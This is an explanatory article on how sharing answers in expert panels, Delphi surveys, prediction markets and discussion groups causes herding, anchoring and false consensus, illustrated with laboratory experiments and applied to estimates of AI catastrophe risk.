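# How seeing other experts' answers affects estimates of AI catastrophe risk

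## Four panel formats and three ways shared answers can mislead

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from people who know a field. Researchers use it when a decision depends on a probability and there are no past cases to count, as with the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe. The meaning of "catastrophe" varies between surveys. Some are about human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human power over the future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a much lower threshold, with more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses as examples.

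Suppose an organiser asks thirty experts for such a probability. The simplest plan is to collect sealed answers and take the median. But one expert may know something that would change the others' answers, and they won't learn it if the answers stay sealed. So many organisers let panel members learn something about each other's answers and then revise their own. The organiser must decide whether members see a median, every individual number, written reasons or names, and whether they have to commit to a first estimate beforehand. This is a hard decision because the same disclosure can spread both knowledge and mistakes, and in either case the final answers may simply end up closer together.

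### The four formats

Classic Delphi is an anonymous survey in separate rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed it early in the Cold War. Members answer alone, the organiser summarises the answers, and everyone reads the summary before answering the same questions again. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes three features that Delphi surveys share: anonymous experts, feedback about the group's opinion and a chance to reconsider. Some organisers return only the median as feedback, whereas Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, used software that returned the mean, the median, the standard deviation, all the written comments and every individual estimate with its confidence interval.

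Real-time Delphi keeps panel members anonymous but has no separate rounds. In the usual procedure, described in *Real-Time Delphi* by the German futures research institute IZT, members can read the others' assessments from the moment the survey opens, and can log in and revise their own as often as they like. The online questionnaire updates with each entry, and this live visibility means that later members see more answers than earlier ones. When Beiderbeck and colleagues ran a real-time Delphi with 110 experts on how COVID-19 would affect European football, well over half joined only after three weeks. The organisers counted easy late entry as an advantage, which it is for a hurried project, but it also means that some members can see many more answers than others before giving their own.

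Members of a prediction market trade contracts instead of answering a questionnaire. Each contract pays, say, one dollar if an event happens. When the contract costs 20 cents, a trader who puts the probability at 30% expects to gain 10 cents by buying. Such purchases push the price up, so observers read the price as the group's probability. Traders stay anonymous and watch the price move, but they don't learn why anyone bought or sold. Outsiders sometimes misread the price. Graefe and Armstrong mention a CNNMoney.com writer who saw a contract on the American bank bail-out of 2008 trading at $80 and thought this meant that 80% of the participants expected the bail-out to pass. A market on human extinction has a further defect, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout.

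In open deliberation, such as a committee meeting, members exchange arguments and know who holds which view, by name or by a fixed pseudonym. Graefe and Armstrong list the well-known faults of such meetings, among them rushed decisions, dominant personalities and junior members who keep their doubts to themselves. An organiser can reduce these problems by having people write down a number before they talk and again, alone, afterwards. Psychologists call this the nominal group technique, or estimate-talk-estimate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer deliberation, in which specialists argued for four months with superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run questions, about threats to humanity that included AI.

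| Format | What a member sees of the others | When | Usual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | A summary of the last round, often with anonymous reasons | After the first estimate | Seldom any payment for accuracy |
| Real-time Delphi | The group's current answers, often with anonymous reasons | Possibly before the first estimate | Seldom any payment for accuracy |
| Prediction market | A price, without reasons or names | Usually before the first trade | Real or play money for each trader's own results |
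| Open deliberation | Numbers, reasons and who holds them | Before or after the first estimate, as the organiser chooses | Standing among colleagues, sometimes prizes |

Timing is the easiest of these features to change. In Graefe and Armstrong's study, five of the eleven market groups began trading at once, while traders in the other six first wrote down their own estimates. Without a first estimate, an organiser cannot tell whether a member agreed with the group all along or deferred to it.

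The same experiment also rewarded people differently depending on the format. Delphi members and people in meetings earned money if their whole group was accurate, so everyone gained by sharing what they knew. Traders competed for prizes within their own group, which gave them a reason to keep good information private until after buying.

The 227 students, in groups of about five, answered ten factual questions that called for percentages. Graefe and Armstrong found no significant overall difference in accuracy between meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and markets. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of the members' independent answers, while nominal groups and markets improved on that average only a little. Students guessing at facts for an hour are very different from specialists judging the future of AI, but the plain average is clearly a strong alternative, and any format that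 gives up independence has to be more accurate to justify its use.

### Herding, anchoring and false consensus

Herding means giving less weight to one's own information because others have answered differently. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) describes three reasons a sensible person might do this: the payoff depends on what others do, as in a bank run; staying near the crowd protects the person's reputation; or the person learns from what others have done. The first reason hardly arises in a survey, and anonymity weakens the second, but panelists can still herd because they learn from each other's answers, even when the panel is perfectly anonymous.

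Learning from other experts' answers can go wrong. In a simple example, experts answer yes or no in turn after hearing the earlier answers, and each has one private piece of evidence that points the right way two times in three. The first two have evidence for yes and say so. The third has evidence for no but also says yes, because two of the three pieces of evidence favour it. Every later expert would then say yes whatever their own evidence, so their answers add no information. Economists call this an information cascade. One time in nine, the first two experts both have misleading evidence, and everyone after them gives the wrong answer too. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, review thirty years of such models and conclude that watching others can pool information efficiently or block learning altogether.

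Panels on AI risk ask for a probability, which reveals more of a person's evidence than a yes or no, so experts' evidence is less likely to be completely hidden from the group. The organiser can still be seriously misled by counting thirty answers as thirty separate pieces of evidence when most of them repeat the first few.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's numerical estimates to move towards numbers they have previously considered (Weber and Röseler, 2025), whether or not those numbers carry information. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations, which psychologists regard as large. The effect shrinks or disappears when the number is random or comes from an unrelated scale, and shrinks when people have incentives. These exceptions are unlikely to reduce anchoring much in a Delphi study, because the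 panel median is on the right scale, looks relevant, and usually reaches people who are not paid for accuracy.

The format of a question can also affect the answers. In a comment under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament between specialists and superforecasters, wrote that the team was surprised by how much answers in its survey of the public differed between asking for a probability and asking for odds. The employee thought the experts were less susceptible because most of them already had considered views. This is plausible, but it is one insider's opinion.

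Herding and anchoring look alike in the data because in both cases a member moves towards the group. A member who herds moves because other people gave the number and would ignore a randomly generated one, but a member who anchors would move towards either. To separate the two, an experimenter has to show some people a number that carries no information about what anyone else thinks.

False consensus is agreement among panel members that reflects their influence on one another rather than independent judgement or greater accuracy. Answers can converge, or become less spread out over time, around a wrong number as easily as a right one, though organisers often take convergence as a sign of progress.

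Language models are an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models about the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the models largely reflect published human estimates and choices that developers made in training. Treating the 241 answers as independent opinions would suggest a consensus that human experts do not have.

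Psychologists use a similar term, "false-consensus effect", for a different idea, a person's tendency to overestimate how many people share their view. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to imagine that a supermarket wanted them to sign a release so it could use their unscripted praise in a television commercial. Those who would have signed guessed that 76% of their peers would sign, and those who would have refused guessed 57%. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, cite a later meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect.

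The false-consensus effect that psychologists describe also appears among people who worry about AI. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated others' long-range forecasts of that risk. Feedback should help here, since panel members who see the real distribution of answers can correct their mistaken impressions. But the same histogram could also produce false consensus in the panel.

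### What independence is worth

Part of the case for keeping answers apart is arithmetic. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, presents the basic result under the name "diversity prediction theorem":

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of the answers

Say three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 10, and they answer 4, 10 and 22. Their squared errors are 36, 0 and 144, an average of 60. The mean of their answers is 12, and their squared distances from that mean are 64, 4 and 100, an average of 56. The difference between the two averages, 4, is the squared error of the mean. This relationship holds for any set of numbers, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes when you expand the squares. For a yes-or-no event, the true value is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

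If the three people now see each other's answers and each moves halfway to the mean, they answer 8, 11 and 17. The average individual squared error falls from 60 to 18 and the variance falls from 56 to 14, but the group's squared error stays at 4. Sharing answers has made the members much more accurate on average without improving the panel's estimate.

Suppose instead that the person who said 22 is persuasive, and the answers become 13, 16 and 19. The average individual error still falls, to 42. But the variance drops to 6, so the group's squared error rises from 4 to 36. A researcher who scored the individuals would report a success here, and one who scored the panel estimate would report a failure, from the same three answers. (Disagreement isn't worth seeking for its own sake, either. A fourth member who answered 100 would add plenty of variance and ruin the mean.)

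The theorem describes a set of answers once the truth is known. An organiser who is planning a panel needs to know how far the members' errors will cancel, and this depends on the correlation r between them, the tendency of any two members to err in the same direction on the same question. If every member's error has variance σ² and every pair of members has the same correlation, the error of the mean of n answers has variance

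σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

With m fully independent members the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For thirty experts with r = 0.3, the effective number is 30/9.7, or about three. Recruiting more people barely helps, since three hundred experts with the same r are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones. Even at r = 0.1, thirty experts are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), on panels of AI judges, derives an upper limit of 1/r on the effective number, however large n becomes. In decision analysis, Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

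Nobody can measure r for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because that requires known outcomes, but other fields give some idea of its size. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels, with 698 experts in all, on questions from their own fields with known answers. Cooke recorded where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty, and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39. If we treat that figure as r, which is only roughly right, thirty such experts are worth about 2.4 independent ones. Cooke notes that scientists on these panels have similar training, follow the same literature and often know each other. A good part of the correlation may therefore exist before an organiser shows the experts each other's answers.

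Averaging also fails to remove errors that everyone shares, and this is hard to notice from inside the panel. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates a judge's lasting bias from the chance variation between judgements. In Arbuzov's model, averaging twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it cuts chance variation to 0.29 of one judge's. The joint answer is much steadier but hardly less biased, so an organiser who repeats the exercise and gets nearly the same number has learned little about whether that number is right.

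Feedback can raise r further. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) warns that once people can see each other's predictions, the predictions become more correlated and the crowd may do worse. But sharing answers is also meant to reduce σ², each individual's error variance, which the formula for m holds fixed. Suppose that feedback doubles r from 0.3 to 0.6 in a panel of thirty and also halves σ². The effective number of judges falls from 3.1 to 1.6, yet the error variance of the mean improves slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31 of the original σ². Whether members should see each other's answers therefore depends on whether individual error falls enough to offset the loss of effective judges, which the formula can't determine.

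In Cooke's data, experts tended to be better calibrated on panels that disagreed more about whether the truth lay higher or lower, but those panels' average estimates tended to have larger percentage errors. Cooke concludes that dependence between experts is "not simply good or bad".

### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but a question about AI catastrophe by 2100, or with no date at all, will not resolve in time to correct anyone. A panel member who gives extinction a 20% chance will probably never learn that the number was too high, and if it was too low, the correction will come too late to be useful. Karger and colleagues suspect that this lack of feedback affects how people argue. In their tournament, specialists and superforecasters did little to change each other's minds, which they find less puzzling if people look for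 confirming evidence when the risk of embarrassing feedback is remote.

Short-run questions are the obvious substitute, but they have not shown whose forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the same tournament's participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. So when a panel converges on an AI question, its organiser has no outcome or clear track record to check whether the panel moved toward the views of its better-informed members or only those of its more insistent ones.

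The answers also span several orders of magnitude, which makes the choice of summary unusually important. Suppose twenty-nine of thirty experts say 0.1% and one says 60%. The median is 0.1%, while the mean is 2.1%, about twenty times as high. Averaging the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and converting back to a probability gives 0.13%. On the log-odds scale, 0.1% and 1% are about as far apart as 1% and 10%. An organiser who shows members "the group's answer" has to pick one of these summaries, and each would pull members toward a different estimate. Real panels are less lopsided but have the same problem. Among the 1,321 researchers in Kauk's comparison, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

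The scale also hides large relative changes. If a member goes from 0.01% to 0.5% after seeing the others' answers, the stated risk has risen fiftyfold, but the change of about half a percentage point is barely visible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100.

Finally, many experts know a good deal about each other's answers before any panel begins. People in the field call their estimate of the risk "p(doom)" and share it in interviews and podcasts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that Wikipedia keeps a list of these estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) prints a list that runs from 10–20% for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, at 20%. The figures can differ between sources and change over time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives Hinton's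 figure as 50%, and says that Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a Californian AI safety bill, went from 20% in 2021 to 80% in 2023.

In a field where estimates have been public for years, panel members give their first estimates before seeing one another's answers, but they have already seen other people's numbers. Sealing the first estimates keeps the organiser from making them more correlated, but it can't remove the correlation that the public numbers have already caused. Anonymity is also weaker here, because a member who defends an extreme number with well-known arguments may be easy to recognise even under a pseudonym.

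## The Zurich laboratory experiment on seeing other people's estimates

Researchers cannot yet score forecasts of AI catastrophe, so most experiments on seeing other people's estimates use questions with known answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran an influential one at ETH Zurich and concluded, in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), that even mild exposure to other people's estimates can make a group less reliable. Other researchers have since disputed this, partly by reanalysing the same data.

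### What the students saw and what they earned

The experimenters recruited 144 students and ran twelve sessions of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy and the number of murders officially registered in 2006. Few students could know the exact answers, but most could make a sensible guess. Each student answered every question five times in a row and learned the correct answer only after the fifth try.

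For two of the six questions, students learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two, they saw the arithmetic mean of the group's twelve answers from the round before. For the last two, they saw a graph of everyone's answers in all earlier rounds and a list of the latest numbers. The experimenters rotated the questions so four groups answered each question under each condition.

An answer within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, one within 20% earned 0.70 and one within 40% earned 0.35. All five answers counted. Nobody earned anything by agreeing with the group or by beating it, and nobody could argue or pull rank. If students moved towards the others, it was probably because they thought this would improve their own answers. (A few had other ideas and typed absurdly large numbers to see how far they could push the mean. The experimenters removed four of these "fun moves"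 from the analysis.)

However, *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) argues that paying people for their own accuracy can make the group's answer worse. People who want the best possible answer will often copy the others, so the group learns less from them.

### The three effects

Lorenz and colleagues called their first result the "social influence effect". Answers converged strongly in both conditions with feedback and hardly at all without it. But the collective error, the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, did not fall significantly.

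The groups became much more unanimous and, at best, slightly more accurate. Lorenz and colleagues report that the groups' deviation from the truth declined slightly, especially when students saw the mean. Some later papers make the result sound worse than it was. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), for example, write in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* that the deviation increased.

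The second result, the "range reduction effect", matters to anyone who uses a panel's range of answers as a guide to where the truth lies. The experimenters counted how many of the twelve answers lay below the truth and how many lay above it, and took the smaller count as the score. A score of 6 means that the truth was in the middle of the answers, and a score of 0 means that it was outside their range. Feedback lowered the score by about one point, and the drop was larger when students saw only the mean than when they saw everyone's history. This result partly overlaps with the first, because when answers bunch around a centre that is off target and barely moves, the truth ends up nearer the edge of the range.

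The measure of the "confidence effect" was students' certainty, which they rated from 1 to 6 after their first and fifth answers. Certainty rose more with feedback than without it. The students never saw each other's ratings, so they were not copying each other's confidence. They apparently took the growing agreement as a sign that they were right.

Even before participants had seen anyone else's estimates, their answers seemed less spread out in the two feedback conditions than in the control condition. The difference came mainly from the crime questions, not the geographical ones. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students who expected the others to see their answers may have avoided extreme ones. If they are right, a private first estimate is not fully independent when the person giving it knows that others will see it later. An expert who thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.001%,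 or 90%, may well report a less extreme number. The organiser would then underestimate the effect of feedback, because some of it would already be present in the first-round answers.

### Why the choice of average mattered

Whether the Zurich groups were wise in the first place depends on how one averages their answers. The figures below combine all first estimates.

| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
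|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland, per square km | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Swiss-Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New inhabitants of Zurich, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The arithmetic mean was too high every time, because a few students gave enormous answers. It was closer to the truth than an individual first estimate in only 21.3% of cases. The geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting back, did much better. It was closer than an individual first estimate in 77.1% of cases, though here errors were also measured on the logarithmic scale, where an answer of half the true value is exactly as wrong as an answer of double.

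Lopsided answers of this kind are common. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) tested first answers to 32 questions and found that the logarithms of the answers were consistent with a bell curve for 84% of the questions.

The experimenters measured collective error with logarithms but showed students the arithmetic mean, because they thought most people would find a geometric mean hard to understand. This probably explains why collective error fell slightly. The typical answer had been too low, and the displayed mean was usually much higher, so students who moved towards it mostly raised their estimates. Mavrodiev and colleagues simulated people who were pulled both towards the group's arithmetic mean and back towards their own first answer. In their simulations the geometric mean always rose, so groups that had started well below the truth improved and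 groups that had started above it got worse. A group that started just below the truth could overshoot it and end up further away.

Expert estimates of AI catastrophe can be just as lopsided. If five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, their arithmetic mean is 12.2%, which is higher than four of the five answers. Averaging their log-odds gives 1.0%, the same as the median. If the organiser then shows them the mean and each expert moves a tenth of the way towards it, measured in percentage points, the mean stays at 12.2%. But the lowest answer rises from 0.01% to 1.2%, the median from 1% to 2.1%, and the log-odds average from 1.0% to 4.9%. An organiser who reports means would therefore conclude that the feedback had no effect, while one who averages log-odds would report a nearly fivefold rise in the panel's estimate.

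The Zurich results don't show which average is right for AI risk. Averaging logarithms worked in that experiment because the enormous answers were wrong, which the experimenters could check. If the expert who says 50% understands the problem best, averaging log-odds gives the panel's best answer too little influence.

### Better individuals, same group

In the first published reply, *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) reanalysed the Zurich data and found that individual students' answers became more accurate when they saw each other's. More accurate answers also earned more money, so on Farrell's reading the rise in confidence accompanied a real improvement.

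In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut (2011) accepted that individuals had gained, adding that the diversity prediction theorem implies such a gain when answers converge and the group's error stays the same. But he argued that the group still lost something. An outsider who sees a team of confident experts with slightly different answers may assume that the truth lies somewhere between them, when it is now at the edge of their range. Rauhut called this "collective tunnel vision".

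Rauhut's objection about confidence is that students learned their earnings only after rating their certainty. This doesn't seem a strong objection. Students could expect hearing eleven other guesses to improve their own even without seeing their scores, and for most students it did. Their confidence in their own answers was therefore at least partly justified. But an organiser would be wrong to treat increased confidence among twelve people as evidence that the panel estimate had improved.

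Farrell and the Zurich team mostly agree about the data but disagree about whether to judge success by individual answers or by the panel estimate.

### Networks with and without a dominant member

A larger experiment, reported in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017), found that the average could improve too. Participants in online groups of forty estimated quantities such as the number of calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered alone and then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to.

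In thirteen groups, every member was connected to four others. In another thirteen, one randomly chosen member was connected to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer. People in a control condition revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

Becker's dissertation of the same title (2018) reports on all 1,360 participants. In the groups without a dominant member, the spread of answers fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group mean fell by 10%, with reductions in twelve of the thirteen groups. People who revised alone improved by only 3%, and their group means did not improve significantly.

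The mean moved because people whose first answers were accurate tended to revise less, even after Becker allowed for how far they were from their neighbours. The others moved towards them, so the accurate members had more influence on the group even though nobody knew who they were. If everyone had shifted the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours' average, the rises and falls would have roughly cancelled out and the mean would have barely changed.

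The median also improved because people usually underestimate large counts, while a few high guesses lift the mean above the median. Moving towards the mean therefore usually brings the typical answer closer to the truth. In the groups without a dominant member, the mean was on the same side of the median as the true answer in 21 of 24 counting tasks. When the questions asked for percentages, this was true in 18 of 35, about what chance would produce. Researchers' estimates of AI extinction risk also have a mean well above their median, so a panel that sees its own mean would probably raise its estimates. That would be an improvement only if the true risk is higher than the typical expert thinks.

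In the groups with a dominant member, the error of the mean fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group in the right direction, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group the wrong way. The field of AI risk looks a little like these groups, because a handful of famous people's estimates reach almost everyone. An organiser who shows a panel all its members' answers, without names, at least gives the lesser-known members' answers the same prominence as the others.

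Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. He may be right, but an even larger experiment did not replicate the improvement. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, recruited 4,000 people in groups of twenty. In half of the groups, members exchanged only numbers over five rounds of answers, much as in Zurich. The mean became more accurate in 45% of those groups, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Groups improved when the members who revised least were more accurate than the rest, and got worse when they were less accurate. The mechanism from 2017 therefore seems real, but an organiser can't count on the members who revise least being the more accurate ones.

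### The starting distribution

In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) describes centralisation, the concentration of influence in a few people, as the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) think this is incomplete. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the Zurich students, and found that the effect of influence depends on how people's answers are distributed before they see anyone else's.

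In their model, the group's answer after influence is

ω × (the influential person's first answer) + (1 − ω) × (the mean of all first answers),

where ω runs from 0, when everyone has an equal say, to 1, when one person decides everything. Suppose nine people say 1% and a tenth says 91%. The mean is 10%. If the truth is near 1%, a randomly chosen leader will pull the group the right way nine times in ten. When a few wild answers distort the mean, even an arbitrary leader is likely to help. When answers are more evenly spread, it is usually better for everyone to have an equal say. The four experiments fitted this pattern. Influence was more likely to improve the group's mean when the first answers had a long upper tail.

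However, Almaatouq and colleagues score groups by the arithmetic mean, and part of the benefit they find comes from correcting a mean that a few extreme answers had distorted. An organiser can get much of the same protection against outliers by taking the median of the estimates people gave before seeing anyone else's.

Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát measured this idea with φ, the share of group members whose first answers lie on the same side of the mean as the truth. In the other half of their groups, members discussed the question in a chatroom for three minutes. Discussion improved the mean in 69% of groups when φ was above one half and in 40% when it was below. A group's success depended heavily on whether its most talkative member started on the correct side of the mean, and talkative members were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. Whether φ was above or below one half made little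 difference in groups that exchanged only numbers. Exchanging only numbers gives no single person much influence, so it is less likely than conversation to correct a bad average or make a good one worse.

For the five experts above, whose mean estimate is 12.2%, φ is 0.8 if the true risk is below the mean and 0.2 if it is above. To use φ to decide whether to let them talk, the organiser would need to know which side of 12.2% the true risk is on, but the true risk is what the panel is meant to estimate.

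### How little people move

Most people in these experiments keep much of their first answer, so it is easy to exaggerate how much other people's answers influence them. Psychologists often measure the use of advice by how far a person moves toward it, as a share of the gap between the first answer and the advice. Someone who first says 100, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%.

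In the groups of forty where everyone had four neighbours, the spread of estimates fell by 43% over two revisions. If all members put the same weight on their neighbours' average each time, that weight was roughly 25%. A member who thought each of the four neighbours was as well informed as they were should have given the average a weight of 80% in the first revision, so by that standard people learned much less from each other than they could have.

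Moving only a little toward other people's answers is usually a mistake for the individual, because the average of several people's answers tends to be more accurate than one's own. It can help the group, though, because those answers still carry independent information. The Zurich students who saw the arithmetic mean also had good reason to resist it, since it was usually a poor estimate.

Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) reanalysed the Zurich data in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* and found that students whose answers were closer to the truth revised them less. They propose improving the group's estimate by treating this resistance as a clue to who knows something. The clue may be less reliable on a panel about AI risk, because experts can be stubborn for reasons other than knowledge, such as having defended a number in public for years.

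In an experiment on estimating the number of objects in a jar, Kao (2018) showed participants invented guesses attributed to other people. According to a summary by The Living Library, participants gave more weight to guesses higher than their own and tended to discount lower ones, even though the lower guesses were sometimes more accurate. If people treated probabilities the same way, feedback would push a panel's estimates upwards whatever the evidence, but a habit from counting objects may not carry over to judging catastrophes. Kao also developed a corrected mean that stayed accurate with or without social influence, but it relies on knowing how people typically err on that kind of question, which nobody knows for AI catastrophe.

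*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes a laboratory version of Delphi in which anonymous participants influenced each other substantially, even though they saw very little and even on purely logical questions. Most of the learning came from participants who had admitted to being undecided. Groups did badly on "tricky" questions, those that many people answer confidently but wrongly. This is worrying for AI risk, where confident experts disagree so widely that many of them must be far off.

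### When sharing numbers helps and when it harms

In all the experiments described so far, people answered once before seeing anyone else's answer. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, tested what happens when people see others' answers first. About 1,700 people gave roughly 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions, on topics from the breed of a dog to the likelihood of political events. In one condition, people saw the crowd's current answer before giving their own, as later members of a real-time Delphi can. This was the median so far for numerical questions and the most popular answers for multiple-choice questions.

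On numerical questions, the final crowd answer beat 66% of independent individuals when nobody had seen other people's answers, and 63% when people had seen the running median. On multiple-choice questions, the figure fell from 60% to 57%. Showing people the three most recent answers, or three answers from the most confident participants, made no significant difference.

The first three people in each crowd saw no one else's answers, so the accuracy of a crowd's early answers was a matter of luck. When those answers were poor, crowds that saw the running consensus did not recover, while crowds that saw only a few individual answers did. Simoiu and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to anchoring, although some people may have followed the earlier answers because they trusted them, which would be herding.

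Showing people the running median did little harm on average, much less than people sometimes expect from live visibility. The crowd beat slightly fewer individuals when the median was shown, but its answers to numerical questions were a little closer to the truth, with an average relative error of 0.19 compared with 0.22 without the median. An organiser who runs only one panel could still get one that starts badly.

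Sharing numbers is therefore a good way to improve each member's own answer, provided members have already given a first estimate. It can also improve the panel estimate when the better-informed members stick to their estimates and no one person's number dominates. It is likely to do harm when people see a consensus before forming a view, when a prominent member is wrong, or when the displayed average is further from the truth than the typical answer.

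The form of the feedback seems to matter less than its timing. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found similar gains in accuracy whether people saw all the estimates or only their average. But an average hides most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe. Showing the whole distribution would at least let a member who answered 0.1% see whether a mean of 12% reflects a common view or one colleague's answer of 50%.

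## Classic Delphi and the experiments with false feedback

Members of a classic Delphi panel give a first estimate before they see anyone else's, so none of them starts from a running consensus, unlike some participants in Simoiu and colleagues' experiment. The summary they see afterwards can still influence them. Researchers have studied how strongly by comparing answers before and after feedback, and in a few cases by showing panels made-up results.

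### From RAND to a survey in rounds

RAND's first studies of expert judgement looked for better ways to combine separate opinions. In 1953, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added a step in which experts saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. The procedure, called Delphi, became popular in the 1960s, after Helmer and Theodore Gordon used it to forecast technology. Linstone and Turoff (1975), editors of the collection *The Delphi Method*, thought that the number of Delphi studies might have reached 1,000 by 1974.

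In an earlier RAND report with the same title, Dalkey (1969) complains that much of the conversation in meetings serves the interests of individuals or the group and does nothing to solve the problem. He adds this to the familiar complaints about dominant talkers and pressure to agree. A Delphi organiser therefore keeps answers anonymous, controls what feedback the panel receives, and computes the group's answer from everyone's final estimates, including those of members who still disagree.

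Suppose seven experts privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The organiser calculates the median (3%) and the quartiles (0.5% and 20%), which mark off the middle half of the answers. The experts see these three numbers and answer again. In the usual procedure, which OBrien (1978) describes in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, anyone whose answer is unusual also has to justify it in writing, and everyone receives the justifications before the next round. The organiser repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing much.

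Only people far from the middle are asked to give reasons, so the expert who says 60% can avoid the extra work by changing the answer to 20%. This incentive is small, but it always pushes towards agreement.

Many organisers treat agreement as the goal and keep going while answers are still converging. M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's collection, propose stopping when the distribution of answers is stable, whatever its shape. If a panel on AI risk settled into one camp near 0.1% and another near 20%, their rule would have the organiser stop and report both. An organiser who insisted on a narrow spread would keep asking until people changed their answers or gave up.

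Some experts do drop out. OBrien cites a Delphi study that lost about 80% of its members and two others in which only about 30% of people responded. If the experts at 0.1% and 60% drop out of the panel of seven, the remaining answers run from 0.5% to 20%, and the panel appears to have converged even though nobody has changed their mind. An organiser can check for this by comparing the first and last answers of the people who stayed.

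### What Dalkey's students did with the median

In 1968, Dalkey's team at RAND paid students, mostly from UCLA, to answer general-knowledge questions in groups of 11 to 30. They estimated, for example, how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965 and how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to guess. Between rounds, they saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. The experiments produced about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions.

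Two students' guesses on the same question could differ by a factor of 10,000, about the gap between a 0.005% and a 50% chance of catastrophe. After feedback, the guesses were much closer together but still varied widely.

Dalkey compared the first- and second-round medians on 220 questions. The median became more accurate on 89 and less accurate on 51, and it stayed the same on 80. None of the eleven groups had more losses than gains, so the improvement was probably not luck. But it was small, and Dalkey noted that accuracy had increased much less than agreement. Individual scores improved a lot, largely because people with extreme first answers moved towards the median. Farrell later found much the same pattern in the Zurich data.

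Feedback also made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, the group's average error rose roughly in proportion to the spread of answers, so groups that agreed closely were usually more accurate. In the second round, the same spread came with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. Organisers who use disagreement as a rough guide to uncertainty should therefore measure it in the first estimates, because the final spread would make the panel look more reliable than it is.

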